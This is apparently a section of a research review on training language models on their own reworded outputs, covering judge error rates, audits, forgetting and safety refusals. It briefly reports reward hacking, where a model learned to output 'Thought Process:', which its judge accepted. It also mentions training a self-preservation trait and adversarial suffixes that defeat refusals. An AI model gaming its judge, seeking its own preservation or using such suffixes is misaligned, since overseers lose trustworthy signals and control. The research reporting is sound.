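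Language model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Cai and colleagues (2025) on 500 competition mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2 percent of right answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. One exception, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39 percent of right ones. Adding more judges helps less than expected because they make similar mistakes. Kohli (2026) found that the votes of nine leading models together carried about as much information as two independent votes.

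A reference answer makes a judge better at spotting wrong conclusions. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models look for errors in 237 step-by-step physics solutions. Showing the models the correct answer raised their average accuracy, with sound and faulty solutions weighted equally, from 64 to 80 percent.

Much of this came from the models comparing a solution's conclusion with the reference. When the researchers gave a faulty solution's own wrong answer as the reference, the share of these solutions that the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points, to well below its level with no reference. When they paired a sound solution with a wrong reference, the share flagged rose by 58 points. In 83 percent of the newly flagged cases, the model placed the supposed error in an intermediate step. A bad reference can therefore lead a judge to reject a good answer and give a specific but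 false reason.

Some judges will accept a response that consists of a single colon. This is unlikely to matter when a fixed model answers each question a few times, because the model can't learn to exploit it. It matters more when a developer trains a model, such as a rewriter, against the judge. In a reinforcement learning experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94 percent of a model's outputs eventually became the words "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted.

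### Measuring similarity

*RAFT* compares the meaning of whole texts numerically. A sentence encoder, $\phi$, turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of a rewording $\tilde{y}$ to the reference $y_{\text{ref}}$ is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

$$s = \frac{\phi(y_{\text{ref}})^\top \phi(\tilde{y})}{\|\phi(y_{\text{ref}})\|\,\|\phi(\tilde{y})\|}.$$

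RAFT keeps the rewording if $s$ is at least 0.8 and otherwise uses the reference.

This check is fast and needs no final answer, but it measures similarity in meaning only roughly and doesn't measure correctness. Changing 66 to 60 or leaving out the word "not" can make an answer wrong while barely changing its similarity score, and a correct solution that uses another method may score low. The filter also favours rewordings that change little, since a word-for-word copy scores exactly 1, and these do the least to make the training text more probable for the model.

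RAFT's appendix compares thresholds using SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, and questions about culture. The general score comes from MS-Bench, a set of open-ended questions:

| Threshold | Accuracy on culture questions | General score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accept everything) | 13.3 | 60.5 |
| 0.8 | 19.7 | 65.0 |
| 1.0 (accept only identical text) | 13.1 | 55.0 |

These figures are weak evidence for 0.8. The scores at 1.0 are the same as those the paper gives for ordinary fine-tuning, and the scores at 0.8 are the same as those for the full RAFT method, which adds a second form of training, so the comparison probably mixes the effects of the filter and that training. With the refined data alone, the model scored 14.8 and 58.5. The accuracy figures are also consistent with a test of only about 60 questions, in which case the gap between 13.3 and 19.7 is about four questions. None of these scores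 measures how many wrong rewordings the filter accepted.

A later step in RAFT merges each accepted rewording with the reference and has several language models score the result from 0 to 1. The result passes if its average score is at least 0.8, although the instructions describe scores of 0.8 to 0.9 as only "mostly correct".

### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A check on the final answer accepts any solution that ends with the correct answer, even if the reasoning is wrong. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives an example in which a model writes down a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line gives the correct answer, x = 73. Fine-tuning on this solution would train the model to produce the wrong steps as well as the correct answer.

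Right answers reached without sound reasoning seem to be rare on easy problems. Ren, Zhai and colleagues looked for solutions that reach the right answer by guessing, searching through candidates or extending a pattern without proof. The rate was 2.2 percent on common mathematics problems, 28.3 percent on Olympiad problems and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics solutions, 24 of the 154 with a right final answer (16 percent) contained a false step.

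The figures from Ren, Zhai and colleagues may be too low, because their automatic detector found only 61 percent of the cases that experts had confirmed. But the figures also include some valid reasoning. In one example, the task is to find six consecutive primes with a given product. The model estimates their size, searches nearby and multiplies candidates until the product matches. Ren, Zhai and colleagues class this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. Yet a number has only one prime factorisation, so a match proves that the answer is right, and a developer might be happy to train on the solution.

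Definitions of a flaw also differ between papers. Under the audit instructions in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a skipped step is a flaw, whereas Yeadon and colleagues count only false statements. A sound solution that skips steps would fail only under the first definition, so rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

Correct answers reached by luck are most common when a question has few possible answers, as in ECQA, where Mistral often answered correctly through unsound reasoning. A random guess among five options is right 20 percent of the time, and ten such guesses include at least one right answer 89 percent of the time.

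Wang and colleagues check both the final answer and the reasoning in their rewriter's output. They check the final answer first, which saves computation because the language model that judges the reasoning only has to process responses that pass. A response with a wrong final answer must therefore pass both checks to be accepted. But when wrong reasoning leads to a right answer, only the language model judge can catch the error.

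Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not audit this judge against human labels, so their pass rates don't show how many of the accepted solutions were sound. An undetected weakness would also affect the data twice, because the same gate is used to reward the rewriter during training and later to select its output.

There is little reason to show the reference to the judge in the second stage. In Yeadon and colleagues' experiment, giving the models the correct answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they caught by 30 percentage points. The share they caught of solutions with right answers but false steps fell by 8 points, though the margin of error includes no change. Ren, Zhai and colleagues hide the reference from their detector so that it has to assess the argument itself.

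### What the human audits measured

People have audited the checks used in SSR and S3FT, but only on small samples. The ranges below are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published figures:

| Check | Responses | Agreement with people | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3FT, last number on GSM8K | 50 | 96% | 87–99% |
| S3FT, Mistral 7B on reading comprehension | 200 | 86% | 81–90% |
| SSR, Mixtral 8x7B | 175 | 96% | 92–98% |
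| SSR, matching phrases | 175 | 86.6% | 81–91% |

In the SSR audit, Gupta and colleagues checked only whether a response answered the question or declined to answer it, which is a narrower test than equivalence. Their first method, a search for phrases such as "I don't know", missed many other ways of declining that the language model detected. The 96 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how well the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

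The S3FT figures concern correctness, but they combine false accepts and false rejects. An accuracy of 86 percent on 200 responses means 28 mistakes. If the judge accepted 66 percent of the sample, the same share as in the training set, it accepted 132 answers. Depending on how many of the mistakes were false accepts, anywhere from 0 to 28 of those answers (up to 21 percent) could have been wrong.

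### How errors add up

The share of wrong answers in the training set depends on the model as well as the check. Let $c$ be the share of the model's answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that the check accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Among the accepted answers, the share that are wrong is

$$\frac{f(1-c)}{t\,c + f(1-c)}.$$

Suppose the check accepts 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, and there are 1,000 questions. If the model is right on half of them, the check accepts 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so 10 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right on only a fifth, the check accepts 180 right answers and 80 wrong ones, and 31 percent are wrong. The last column below repeats the calculation with the error rates that Cai and colleagues measured for a language model:

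| Share of answers that are right | Wrong among accepted, 90/10 check | Wrong among accepted, Cai and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 4% |
| 50% | 10% | 29% |
| 20% | 31% | 62% |
| 5% | 68% | 88% |

Repeated attempts make this worse. If the model always gets a question wrong and the check accepts 10 percent of wrong answers, one attempt produces a false accept 10 percent of the time. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one is

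$$1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.65.$$

Sampling more answers per question gives the checker more chances to accept a wrong one. Suppose the checker accepts 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, independently on each attempt, and one accepted answer is kept per question. If the model always solves 500 of 1,000 questions and never solves the other 500, one attempt per question gives 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones. Ten attempts give about 500 right answers and 326 wrong ones, so the wrong share rises from 10 to 39 percent. Coverage rises from 500 questions to about 826, but most of the added answers are wrong. With 32 attempts, the chance of accepting a wrong answer to a question the model never solves is 97 percent.

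This assumes that the check's mistakes are independent. If the model repeats the same wrong answer and the check always treats it the same way, ten attempts are no riskier than one. Real checks probably fall between these two cases. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, although differences in question difficulty may explain part of it.

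### Why the check should be strict

If the check wrongly rejects a correct answer, the procedure uses a rewording or the reference answer instead, which is less probable under the model but still teaches the correct answer. If the check wrongly accepts an incorrect answer, the model trains on an error it already tends to make and doesn't see the reference answer that could have corrected it.

Wu and colleagues' experiment with training Llama only on wrong answers suggests that accepting wrong answers mainly harms performance on the trained task. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang (2026) tested varying proportions of wrong answers in reinforcement learning, replacing correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. Scores on mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

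The relative costs suggest how strict to be. Let $B$ be the benefit of using a right generated answer instead of the reference, and $C$ the harm of training on a wrong one. Accepting an answer is worthwhile if the probability that it is right exceeds

$$\frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If training on a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as training on a right one does good, the developer needs to be 90 percent sure that an answer is right before using it. A check that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones reaches that level when the model is right half the time. When the model is right only a fifth of the time, an accepted answer has a 69 percent chance of being right, so harder questions need a stricter check.

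Developers can guard against a check's mistakes by counting how many attempts at a question pass. If the model always gets a question wrong and the check accepts 10 percent of wrong answers, one attempt in ten will pass on average, so a single pass is weak evidence that the model can answer the question. Requiring at least three passes out of ten lowers the chance of accepting such a question from 65 to 7 percent, while a question that the model gets right half the time still qualifies 94 percent of the time. However, the developer can no longer stop at the first accepted answer, and the rule gives less protection if the check's mistakes are correlated.

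When a reference answer is available as a fallback, accepting only answers that pass both a rule and a language model's check is usually safer than accepting answers that pass either. TinyV uses a small language model to recheck answers that a rule has rejected, which recovers right answers the rule missed. With Cai and colleagues' error rates and 1,000 answers, half of them right, the rule alone would accept 448 right answers and no wrong ones. If their language model rechecked the rest with the same error rates, it would recover about 44 right answers but add 168 wrong ones. TinyV's model was trained for this job and may do much better, but according to Gupta and Joshi its false-accept rate is unreported.

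False rejects can do harm. If the reference is wrong, rejecting a right answer puts an error into the training set. A check that rejects right answers at random doesn't change the mix of accepted answers, but one that always rejects fractions will teach the model to write decimals. False rejects may also be concentrated on hard questions, whose reference answers tend to be the least probable. Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a language model judging answers without a reference rejected 49 percent of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent in the easiest quarter.

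### An audit procedure

A developer can estimate both error rates by labelling about 500 answers before fine-tuning:

1. Run every reference answer through the check as if the model had written it. A rejection points to a faulty test, a formatting problem or a wrong reference.
2. Fix the prompts, settings and sampling plan before looking at any labels, as *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) does. Otherwise it is easy to adjust the check until it agrees with the sample.
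3. Draw 200 accepted own answers, 200 accepted rewordings and 100 rejected answers, with easy and hard questions in each group. Shuffle them and hide the check's decision from the people labelling them.
4. For each answer, record separately whether the final result is right, whether the reasoning contains a false step, whether the meaning matches the reference, and whether the reference itself is right. Add a label for quality only if the training is meant to teach it.
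5. Have two people label at least part of the sample independently and discuss their disagreements.

Fewer labels are better than many that people can't apply consistently. In a pilot for their physics study, Yeadon and colleagues found that pairs of annotators agreed 93 percent of the time on whether the final answer was right, 86 percent on whether the solution contained an error, and only 43 percent on the exact step where the error occurred. The researchers dropped a rating for coherence because 92 percent of the ratings were the same.

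If a sample of 200 accepted answers contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1.5 percent. With 10 errors, the rate is probably between about 3 and 9 percent, and with 20, between about 7 and 15 percent. A sample of 50 is too small for most decisions, because even if it contains no errors, the true rate could be nearly 6 percent.

If accepted answers are wrong clearly more often than the reference answers they replace, the check needs to be stricter. The developer should first see whether the errors come from a few questions or one type of question, because fixing those has fewer drawbacks than raising the threshold everywhere. If the errors are spread out, the options include more hidden tests, a judge from a different model family, or a higher number of required passes. If many rejected answers are right, fixing the formatting rules is better than lowering the threshold,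 which would also let in more wrong answers.

Any change to the check requires a new sample, because the old sample helped to shape the check. Ren, Zhai and colleagues used 180 of their 300 expert labels to develop their detector and kept the other 120 for a single final test. A different starting model also requires a new audit, even if the check stays the same. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the judge caught 68 percent of wrong answers at first, but only 17 percent as the models writing the answers became stronger.

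## Gains on the task and ability kept elsewhere

Early studies mostly found that models trained on their own text did better at the trained task, and forgot less, than models trained on reference answers. A more controlled comparison from 2026 supports the finding about forgetting but only part of the finding about task performance. There, rewording with a fixed prompt reduced forgetting but gave up some of the task gain. Only a rewriter trained for the purpose kept most of the gain while avoiding most of the forgetting.

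### Rewording every reference answer

Yang and colleagues published their results in 2024, mostly for Llama 2 7B, a chat model from 2023. They used LoRA and usually about 2,000 training examples. As described earlier, training on the OpenFunctions reference answers cost the model about 27 percent of its score on both GSM8K and HumanEval. With reworded answers, GSM8K fell only from 29.42 to 29.11 percent and HumanEval rose from 13.41 to 15.24 percent, so

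$$\text{retention} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{29.11-29.42}{29.42} + \frac{15.24-13.41}{13.41}\right) = \frac{-1.1\% + 13.6\%}{2} = 6.3\%.$$

After training on function calls, the model solved 25 HumanEval problems, up from 22. That gain is too small to show that the training taught it to program. The GSM8K result is firmer because that test has 1,319 problems. The starting model solved 388, the model trained on reworded answers solved 384, and the model trained on reference answers solved 284.

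The improvement on the trained task is much less certain. The OpenFunctions scores are consistent with a test of 112 questions. If that was the test's size, the model trained on reworded answers got 41 questions right, and the model trained on the reference answers got 39.

The same calculation for all three of the single-task training sets gives a less favourable picture. Each cell shows task gain and then retention, in percent, with the other two tests as the unrelated tasks:

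| Training set | Reference answers | Reworded answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFunctions (function calls) | 78 / −27 | 87 / 6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 9 / −9 | 17 / 0 |
| MagiCoder (programming) | 41 / −51 | 37 / −37 |

Training on MagiCoder lowered the model's function-calling score from 19.6 percent to 3.6 percent with reference answers and to 8.0 percent with reworded ones, so rewording prevented just over a quarter of the loss.

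The benefit was also smaller on a newer model. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on OpenFunctions, retention was −7 percent with reference answers and −4 percent with reworded answers. The model hardly improved on the trained task, answering about two more questions correctly with reference answers and three more with reworded answers.

The largest differences were in win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. Llama 2 7B won 66.0 percent of its comparisons before fine-tuning, 23.4 percent after training on GSM8K reference answers, and 66.7 percent after training on reworded versions of those answers.

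Much of this drop may come from a change of style. A model trained on terse solutions will probably answer other questions tersely, and GPT-4 may rate fuller answers higher. The results for OpenHermes, a general data set whose answers come mostly from GPT-4, fit this explanation. Training on 20,000 of its reference answers, ten times the usual number, left the win rate almost unchanged at 65.3 percent. Training on reworded versions of them raised it to 72.9 percent.

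### Using the model's own answers first

The other early result comes from Gupta and colleagues' 2024 study, which tested SSR for teaching Mistral 7B Instruct when to decline a question. On MultiDoc2Dial, a set of conversations about documents, the starting model's decision to answer or decline was correct 63.5 percent of the time. Training on reference answers raised this to 86.0 percent, and SSR to 83.4. On Natural Questions, SSR did slightly better than training on reference answers, with 80.8 percent against 79.8.

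SSR caused much less forgetting than training on reference answers. After training on MultiDoc2Dial, scores on four general benchmarks fell by an average of 16.7 percent (about 8.9 percentage points) with reference answers and 2.3 percent (about 1.2 points) with SSR. More than four fifths of the loss with reference answers came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions.

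The automatic measure of answer quality also favoured SSR, but it is a poor measure. It counts the reference answer's words that appear in the response and does not penalise extra words, so full sentences have an advantage over short phrases. Human ratings are more useful here. On a scale from 0 to 4, two raters gave the model trained on reference answers an average of 3.03 on MultiDoc2Dial, and the SSR model 2.95.

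The order reversed on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Neither fine-tuned model had trained on it. The SSR model scored 2.78, the starting model 2.47 and the model trained on reference answers 1.83. One question asks for the county in which Larkin I. Smith was born. According to the documents, he was born in Poplarville, which is in Pearl River County. The SSR model gave the county, while the other fine-tuned model answered only "Poplarville". The difference of nearly a full point between the two fine-tuned models is hard to dismiss, even though the raters saw only 50 questions from each data set.

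Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared S3FT with rewriting SDFT on the same model. The last two columns below show the fall in TruthfulQA score and the average fall across MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Training set and text | Task accuracy | Fall in TruthfulQA | Average fall on the other three |
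|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reference answers | 53.4 | 11.6 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K, rewriting SDFT | 54.8 | 8.5 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K, S3FT | 56.9 | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| MBPP, reference answers | 32.8 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| MBPP, rewriting SDFT | 35.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| MBPP, S3FT | 39.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Natural Questions, reference answers | 60.0 | 13.9 | 3.1 |
| Natural Questions, rewriting SDFT | 67.1 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Natural Questions, S3FT | 67.1 | 5.5 | 1.4 |

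Averaged over the four tests, reference answers cost 4.4 points after training on GSM8K, 2.7 after MBPP and 5.8 after Natural Questions. S3FT reduced these losses to 2.5, 1.0 and 2.5 points. (The paper's text attributes the last figure to MBPP by mistake, but its table is clear.)

TruthfulQA accounts for 60 to 73 percent of the total loss from fine-tuning on reference answers. Without it, the benefit of S3FT shrinks to between 0.5 and 1.6 points. S3FT still roughly halves the loss on the other three tests, but that loss was small.

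The gain on Natural Questions is harder to interpret because Mistral 7B judged both the training answers and the test answers. S3FT keeps answers that this judge accepts, so the model may have learned to produce such answers as well as to read more accurately. The GSM8K and MBPP scores avoid this problem because they are based on final numbers and program tests.

Zhao and colleagues, who chose replacements for reference answers in the same order of preference as S3FT, measured only mathematics accuracy, so their results provide no evidence about retention. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent. The weighted loss, described earlier, reduces the influence of improbable tokens.

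| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| Reference answers | 23.2 | 11.4 |
| Replaced answers | 30.3 | 19.1 |
| Reference answers, weighted loss | 36.6 | 22.5 |
| Replaced answers, weighted loss | 42.0 | 24.1 |

Replacing the reference answers helped with either loss, but for both models, the weighted loss on the original answers beat ordinary training on the replaced ones. Training Llama on the reference answers made it worse at mathematics than it had been before, so improving on that result was not difficult.

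### Five kinds of training under one setup

The 2026 experiments by Wang and colleagues deserve the most weight because they compare the methods on the same starting models and the same 50,000 mathematics problems. The methods compared are rewriting SDFT, Zhao and colleagues' order of preference with one attempt at each stage, the trained rewriter, and direct reinforcement learning. Every method that generates targets uses the same verifier, and all fine-tuning runs on fixed targets use the same settings for a given model.

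Five benchmarks measure mathematics. Three measure general ability: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and AGIEval, which consists of standardised exam questions, all with the mathematics removed. Each cell gives the relative change in the mathematics average and then in the general average, in percent:

| Training | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 24.0 / −17.3 | 15.4 / −17.6 | 44.9 / −19.2 |
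| Rewriting SDFT | 11.1 / −13.0 | 5.0 / −10.8 | 29.8 / −12.8 |
| Own answers, then rewordings | 4.0 / −10.7 | 7.4 / −10.6 | 37.6 / −15.1 |
| Trained rewriter | 21.6 / −5.2 | 11.8 / −4.5 | 55.2 / −7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.7 / −5.5 | 4.9 / −4.5 | 27.7 / −10.5 |

On every model, both fixed-prompt methods reduced general ability less than ordinary fine-tuning did, but they also improved mathematics less. The trained rewriter caused the smallest loss of general ability on two models and practically tied with reinforcement learning on Llama 3.2 3B. It improved mathematics nearly as much as training on reference answers did on the smallest model, about three quarters as much on the 3B model, and more on Mistral.

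The trained rewriter raised Mistral's mathematics average by 55 percent in relative terms but by only 5.9 percentage points in absolute terms, because the average started at 10.6 percent.

To judge whether a method improves the trade-off or only moves along it, suppose a developer could make a model partway between the starting model and the one trained on reference answers, with gains and losses in proportion. A model 60 percent of the way along would keep 60 percent of the task gain and avoid 40 percent of the general loss. The two shares would always add up to 100 percent, so by this standard a method improves the trade-off only if its total is above 100 percent.

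The next table gives the two shares for each method. It includes Wang and colleagues' experiments with logic puzzles and medical exam questions. Each experiment used a rewriter trained on the same subject.

| Model and task | Rewriting SDFT | Own answers, then rewordings | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, mathematics | 46 / 25 | 17 / 38 | 90 / 70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 32 / 38 | 48 / 40 | 76 / 74 |
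| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 66 / 33 | 84 / 21 | 123 / 62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, logic | 83 / 33 | 80 / 36 | 103 / 78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medicine | 56 / 30 | 80 / 38 | 95 / 95 |

The totals range from 71 to 116 for rewriting SDFT and from 55 to 118 for the model's own answers followed by rewordings. On average, neither method did better than the imaginary compromise. The trained rewriter's totals range from 151 to 190, so it improved the trade-off. Its advantage also held outside mathematics, on the medical questions, where it kept 95 percent of a 14.5-point gain and avoided 95 percent of a 9.6-point loss.

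Individual benchmarks strongly affect the mathematics averages. For Llama 3.2 3B, about half of the gain from training on reference answers came from AMC23, a 40-problem competition where the model solved three more problems than before. For Mistral, nine tenths of the gap between training on reference answers and rewriting SDFT came from the mathematics questions in AGIEval. On the other four tests taken together, rewriting SDFT almost matched training on reference answers.

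Repeated runs with Llama 3.2 3B confirm the general pattern. The average of the published mathematics means rose from 18.9 percent before training to 21.8 with reference answers, 19.9 with rewriting SDFT and 21.7 with the trained rewriter. The general average fell from 45.2 percent to 37.3, 40.3 and 44.0, respectively. The trained rewriter therefore kept about 95 percent of the mathematics gain from reference answers and avoided 85 percent of the general loss. The repeats show that the result does not depend on one favorable run, but every run was tested on the same 40 AMC23 problems.

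### Why the studies disagree

Yang and colleagues, both studies by Gupta and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all found less forgetting when they trained a model on its own text. Their results differ mainly on the trained task. The early studies usually found larger gains there, whereas Wang and colleagues found smaller ones unless they trained the rewriter.

The quality of the reference answers explains part of this. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Llama, training on the reference answers reduced mathematics accuracy by a quarter, so replacing most of them could help even if the replacements taught the model little. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on the reference answers improved every model at mathematics. Their problems came from two collections, and strong models wrote the solutions in one of them, OpenMathReasoning, so a weaker model's rewording could lose useful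 steps.

The size of the rewriting model cannot be the whole explanation, because the trained rewriter is the same small model with an adapter, and its text preserved most of the gain. A small model can evidently reword difficult solutions usefully, but a fixed prompt does not reliably make it do so.

The amount of training data does not fully explain the differences between the results. Zhao and colleagues found a task gain with 48,000 examples, and *RAFT* found almost no benefit from SDFT's rewriting with about 2,000. The results of Yang and colleagues, who used about 2,000 examples, and Wang and colleagues, who used 50,000, might suggest instead that rewording works best with small data sets.

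That study compared rewriting SDFT with training on reference answers, using three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and five kinds of factual material, such as law, science and culture. Averaged over all models and materials, accuracy on the trained material was 15.0 percent with both methods. Both lowered the score on MS-Bench's open-ended questions from 55.5 percent to 43.3 percent. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the score was 42.7 percent with reference answers and 42.6 percent with rewriting SDFT.

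Rewording may have had no effect here because of the kind of material used in training. The starting models answered only 7 to 12 percent of the test questions correctly, so much of the training must have involved facts they did not know. A model can put an answer in its own words, but an unfamiliar name or date in that answer is still improbable to the model.

How a study samples answers from the finished model could also affect the measured gain. Zhao and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem at a temperature of 1, where uncertainty about the next token can lower a model's accuracy. Training a model on its own text tends to make it more certain, so it could raise accuracy in this test without improving the model's reasoning. The strong results for the weighted loss, which also favours tokens the model already assigns high probability, are consistent with this. Testing the same models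 at a temperature of 0 would show how much of the gain remains.

Identical training settings do not guarantee a fair comparison. More probable text produces smaller gradients, so a model may need more steps or a higher learning rate to learn as much from it. The models trained with fixed-prompt methods in the 2026 comparison might have trained too little. To test this, a developer would need to train models with each method at several learning rates, then compare each method's best combinations of gain on the task and loss of other abilities.

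Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, tested a range of learning rates and batch sizes for ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, function calls and questions from the American bar exam, then measured what the model had lost in nine other areas, including programming, general knowledge and mathematics.

On chemistry, the settings with the highest task score raised that score by 36.8 points and lowered general ability by 8.5. A gentler setting raised the task score by 34.6 points and lowered general ability by 1.4. It kept 94 percent of the gain and avoided 84 percent of the loss, for a total of 178 on the yardstick above. That total is as good as the trained rewriter's results, although the models and tasks differ. On function calls, one of the gentler runs scored 1.0 point lower on the task but kept 9.3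 points elsewhere.

The trade-off was worse on the bar exam questions. The best setting gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 elsewhere, and no setting that lost less than 3 points elsewhere gained more than 7.3. A lower learning rate therefore cannot fully replace better training text. But trying one first takes much less effort than training a rewriter, and researchers who skip this step can credit the text with an improvement that a lower learning rate on the reference answers would also have produced.

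### Which abilities fall

Fine-tuning usually lowers scores much more on tests where the model writes an answer than on tests where it chooses from given options. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the loss came from instruction following, programming, mathematics and safety tests. Scores on MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA changed comparatively little.

In the earlier studies, fine-tuning mostly had little effect on general-knowledge scores. MMLU scores barely changed under any of the methods in *RAFT*. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on OpenFunctions changed general-knowledge scores by less than a point, but it lowered GSM8K by eight points and nearly halved the AlpacaEval win rate. A developer who checked only general-knowledge tests would have missed those losses.

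Fine-tuning can badly weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 points, with losses in instruction following and in understanding several languages. One of its tests combines the trained skill with a general one, such as solving a mathematics problem and answering only in lowercase letters. A fine-tuned model may solve more of the problems but fail more questions overall because it doesn't follow the added instruction.

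MMLU is an apparent exception in Wang and colleagues' results. Llama 3.2 3B's score fell from 61.1 to 48.3 percent after training on reference answers, and Mistral's from 52.1 to 38.8. But their version of the test requires the model to reason step by step and then write its chosen letter inside a LaTeX box, rather than simply choose an option. After training on mathematics solutions, a model might reason badly about history or put something other than a letter in the box, and the published scores do not distinguish these failures.

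The trained rewriter's main advantage is on tests such as MMLU. With it, Llama 3.2 3B kept an MMLU score of 58.5 percent. Some of the ten-point lead over training on reference answers could come from a preserved ability to write answers in the required form, rather than from preserved knowledge. That ability is still useful, because a model must be able to put its knowledge into an answer. Scoring the same questions by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters would help to separate the two effects.

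TruthfulQA results are harder to interpret because they differ between studies. Scores fell by 8 to 14 points in Gupta and colleagues' 2025 study but stayed stable in those of Yang and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues. The three studies used different models, data and training settings, and none of the groups explains the discrepancy. Gupta and colleagues' average is a weak basis for ranking methods because two thirds of the loss comes from this one unstable test.

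A useful set of checks can be small. Joshi and colleagues used the chemistry experiment to select three of their nine areas: general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests. For the other two tasks, checking these three areas led to the same training settings as checking all nine. This worked because most abilities tended to fall together, so tasks that damage one particular ability may need a different set.

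### Larger models, adapters and repeated runs

The direct comparisons between reference answers and the fixed-prompt methods use models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Using a larger model within that range did not remove the problem. When Yang and colleagues trained the 13B version of Llama 2 on GSM8K, retention was −28 percent with reference answers and −20 percent with reworded ones, both worse than for the 7B version. Most of the loss was again in function calling.

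Joshi and colleagues repeated their study with a somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, and again found that aggressive settings caused severe forgetting and gentler ones did not. They did not test rewording in this repeat.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) comes closer to a larger replication. It trained Qwen3-32B to show one of two traits, concern for animal welfare or a tendency towards self-preservation. The training texts came in two versions with matching content, one written by the model itself and the other by a stronger teacher model. The model kept more of its accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, when trained on its own versions, but it showed the traits more strongly when trained on the teacher's.

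The result comes from three training runs per condition and shows the same pattern as the fixed-prompt methods in the 2026 mathematics comparison, with better retention but weaker learning. However, the alternative training data was text from another language model rather than answers written by people, and a trait is easier to teach than a difficult skill.

Most of the early results come from training with LoRA, which makes them harder to compare with Wang and colleagues' full training. In the one direct check, Yang and colleagues fully trained Llama 2 7B on GSM8K. Rewording barely changed the task score (35.0 percent against 34.9) but raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 23.0 to 61.2 percent. The benefit for retention therefore does not depend on LoRA, but the benefit for the task nearly disappeared without it.

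The early studies' tables also give single scores without error ranges. Even the starting scores vary with the test procedure. Gupta and colleagues measured the same Mistral model at 44.7 percent on GSM8K in their 2024 study and 40.3 percent in their 2025 study. That 4.4-point difference is larger than S3FT's 3.5-point lead over fine-tuning on reference answers on the same test. Comparisons within a study avoid this problem, but a developer cannot rank methods using scores from different papers.

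## Effects on safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can weaken these refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B complied with more harmful requests after training on school mathematics, sentiment classification or programming. The paper treats this as another case of forgetting.

If that is right, training a model on text close to its own should protect refusals as it protects other abilities. The first few tokens of a response may matter most, because a model that has started to comply with a harmful request usually continues. Terse reference answers train the model to skip its usual openings and begin with the answer itself. Training on its own answers preserves those openings.

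### Refusals after rewording

The table gives the percentage of safe responses that Yang and colleagues recorded on AdvBench, first without and then with an adversarial suffix (text added to stop the model from refusing):

| Model and training set | Before training | Reference answers | Reworded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 99.8 / 88.9 | 82.1 / 54.8 | 87.1 / 65.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 99.8 / 88.9 | 81.7 / 26.5 | 97.3 / 72.7 |
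| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 99.8 / 88.9 | 86.5 / 52.7 | 96.2 / 86.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | 99.8 / 98.9 | 94.4 / 88.3 | 97.3 / 94.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenFunctions | 95.6 / 94.8 | 88.9 / 79.8 | 92.1 / 96.2 |

Rewording helped in every row, but the amount depended on the data. With the suffix, it prevented about a third of the loss from training the 7B model on GSM8K, three quarters with Dolly and more than nine tenths with Alpaca, another set of general instructions. Fallback may explain part of the difference. The model solved only 29 percent of GSM8K problems before training, so it may have failed to reword many solutions correctly, which would have left more reference answers in the training set.

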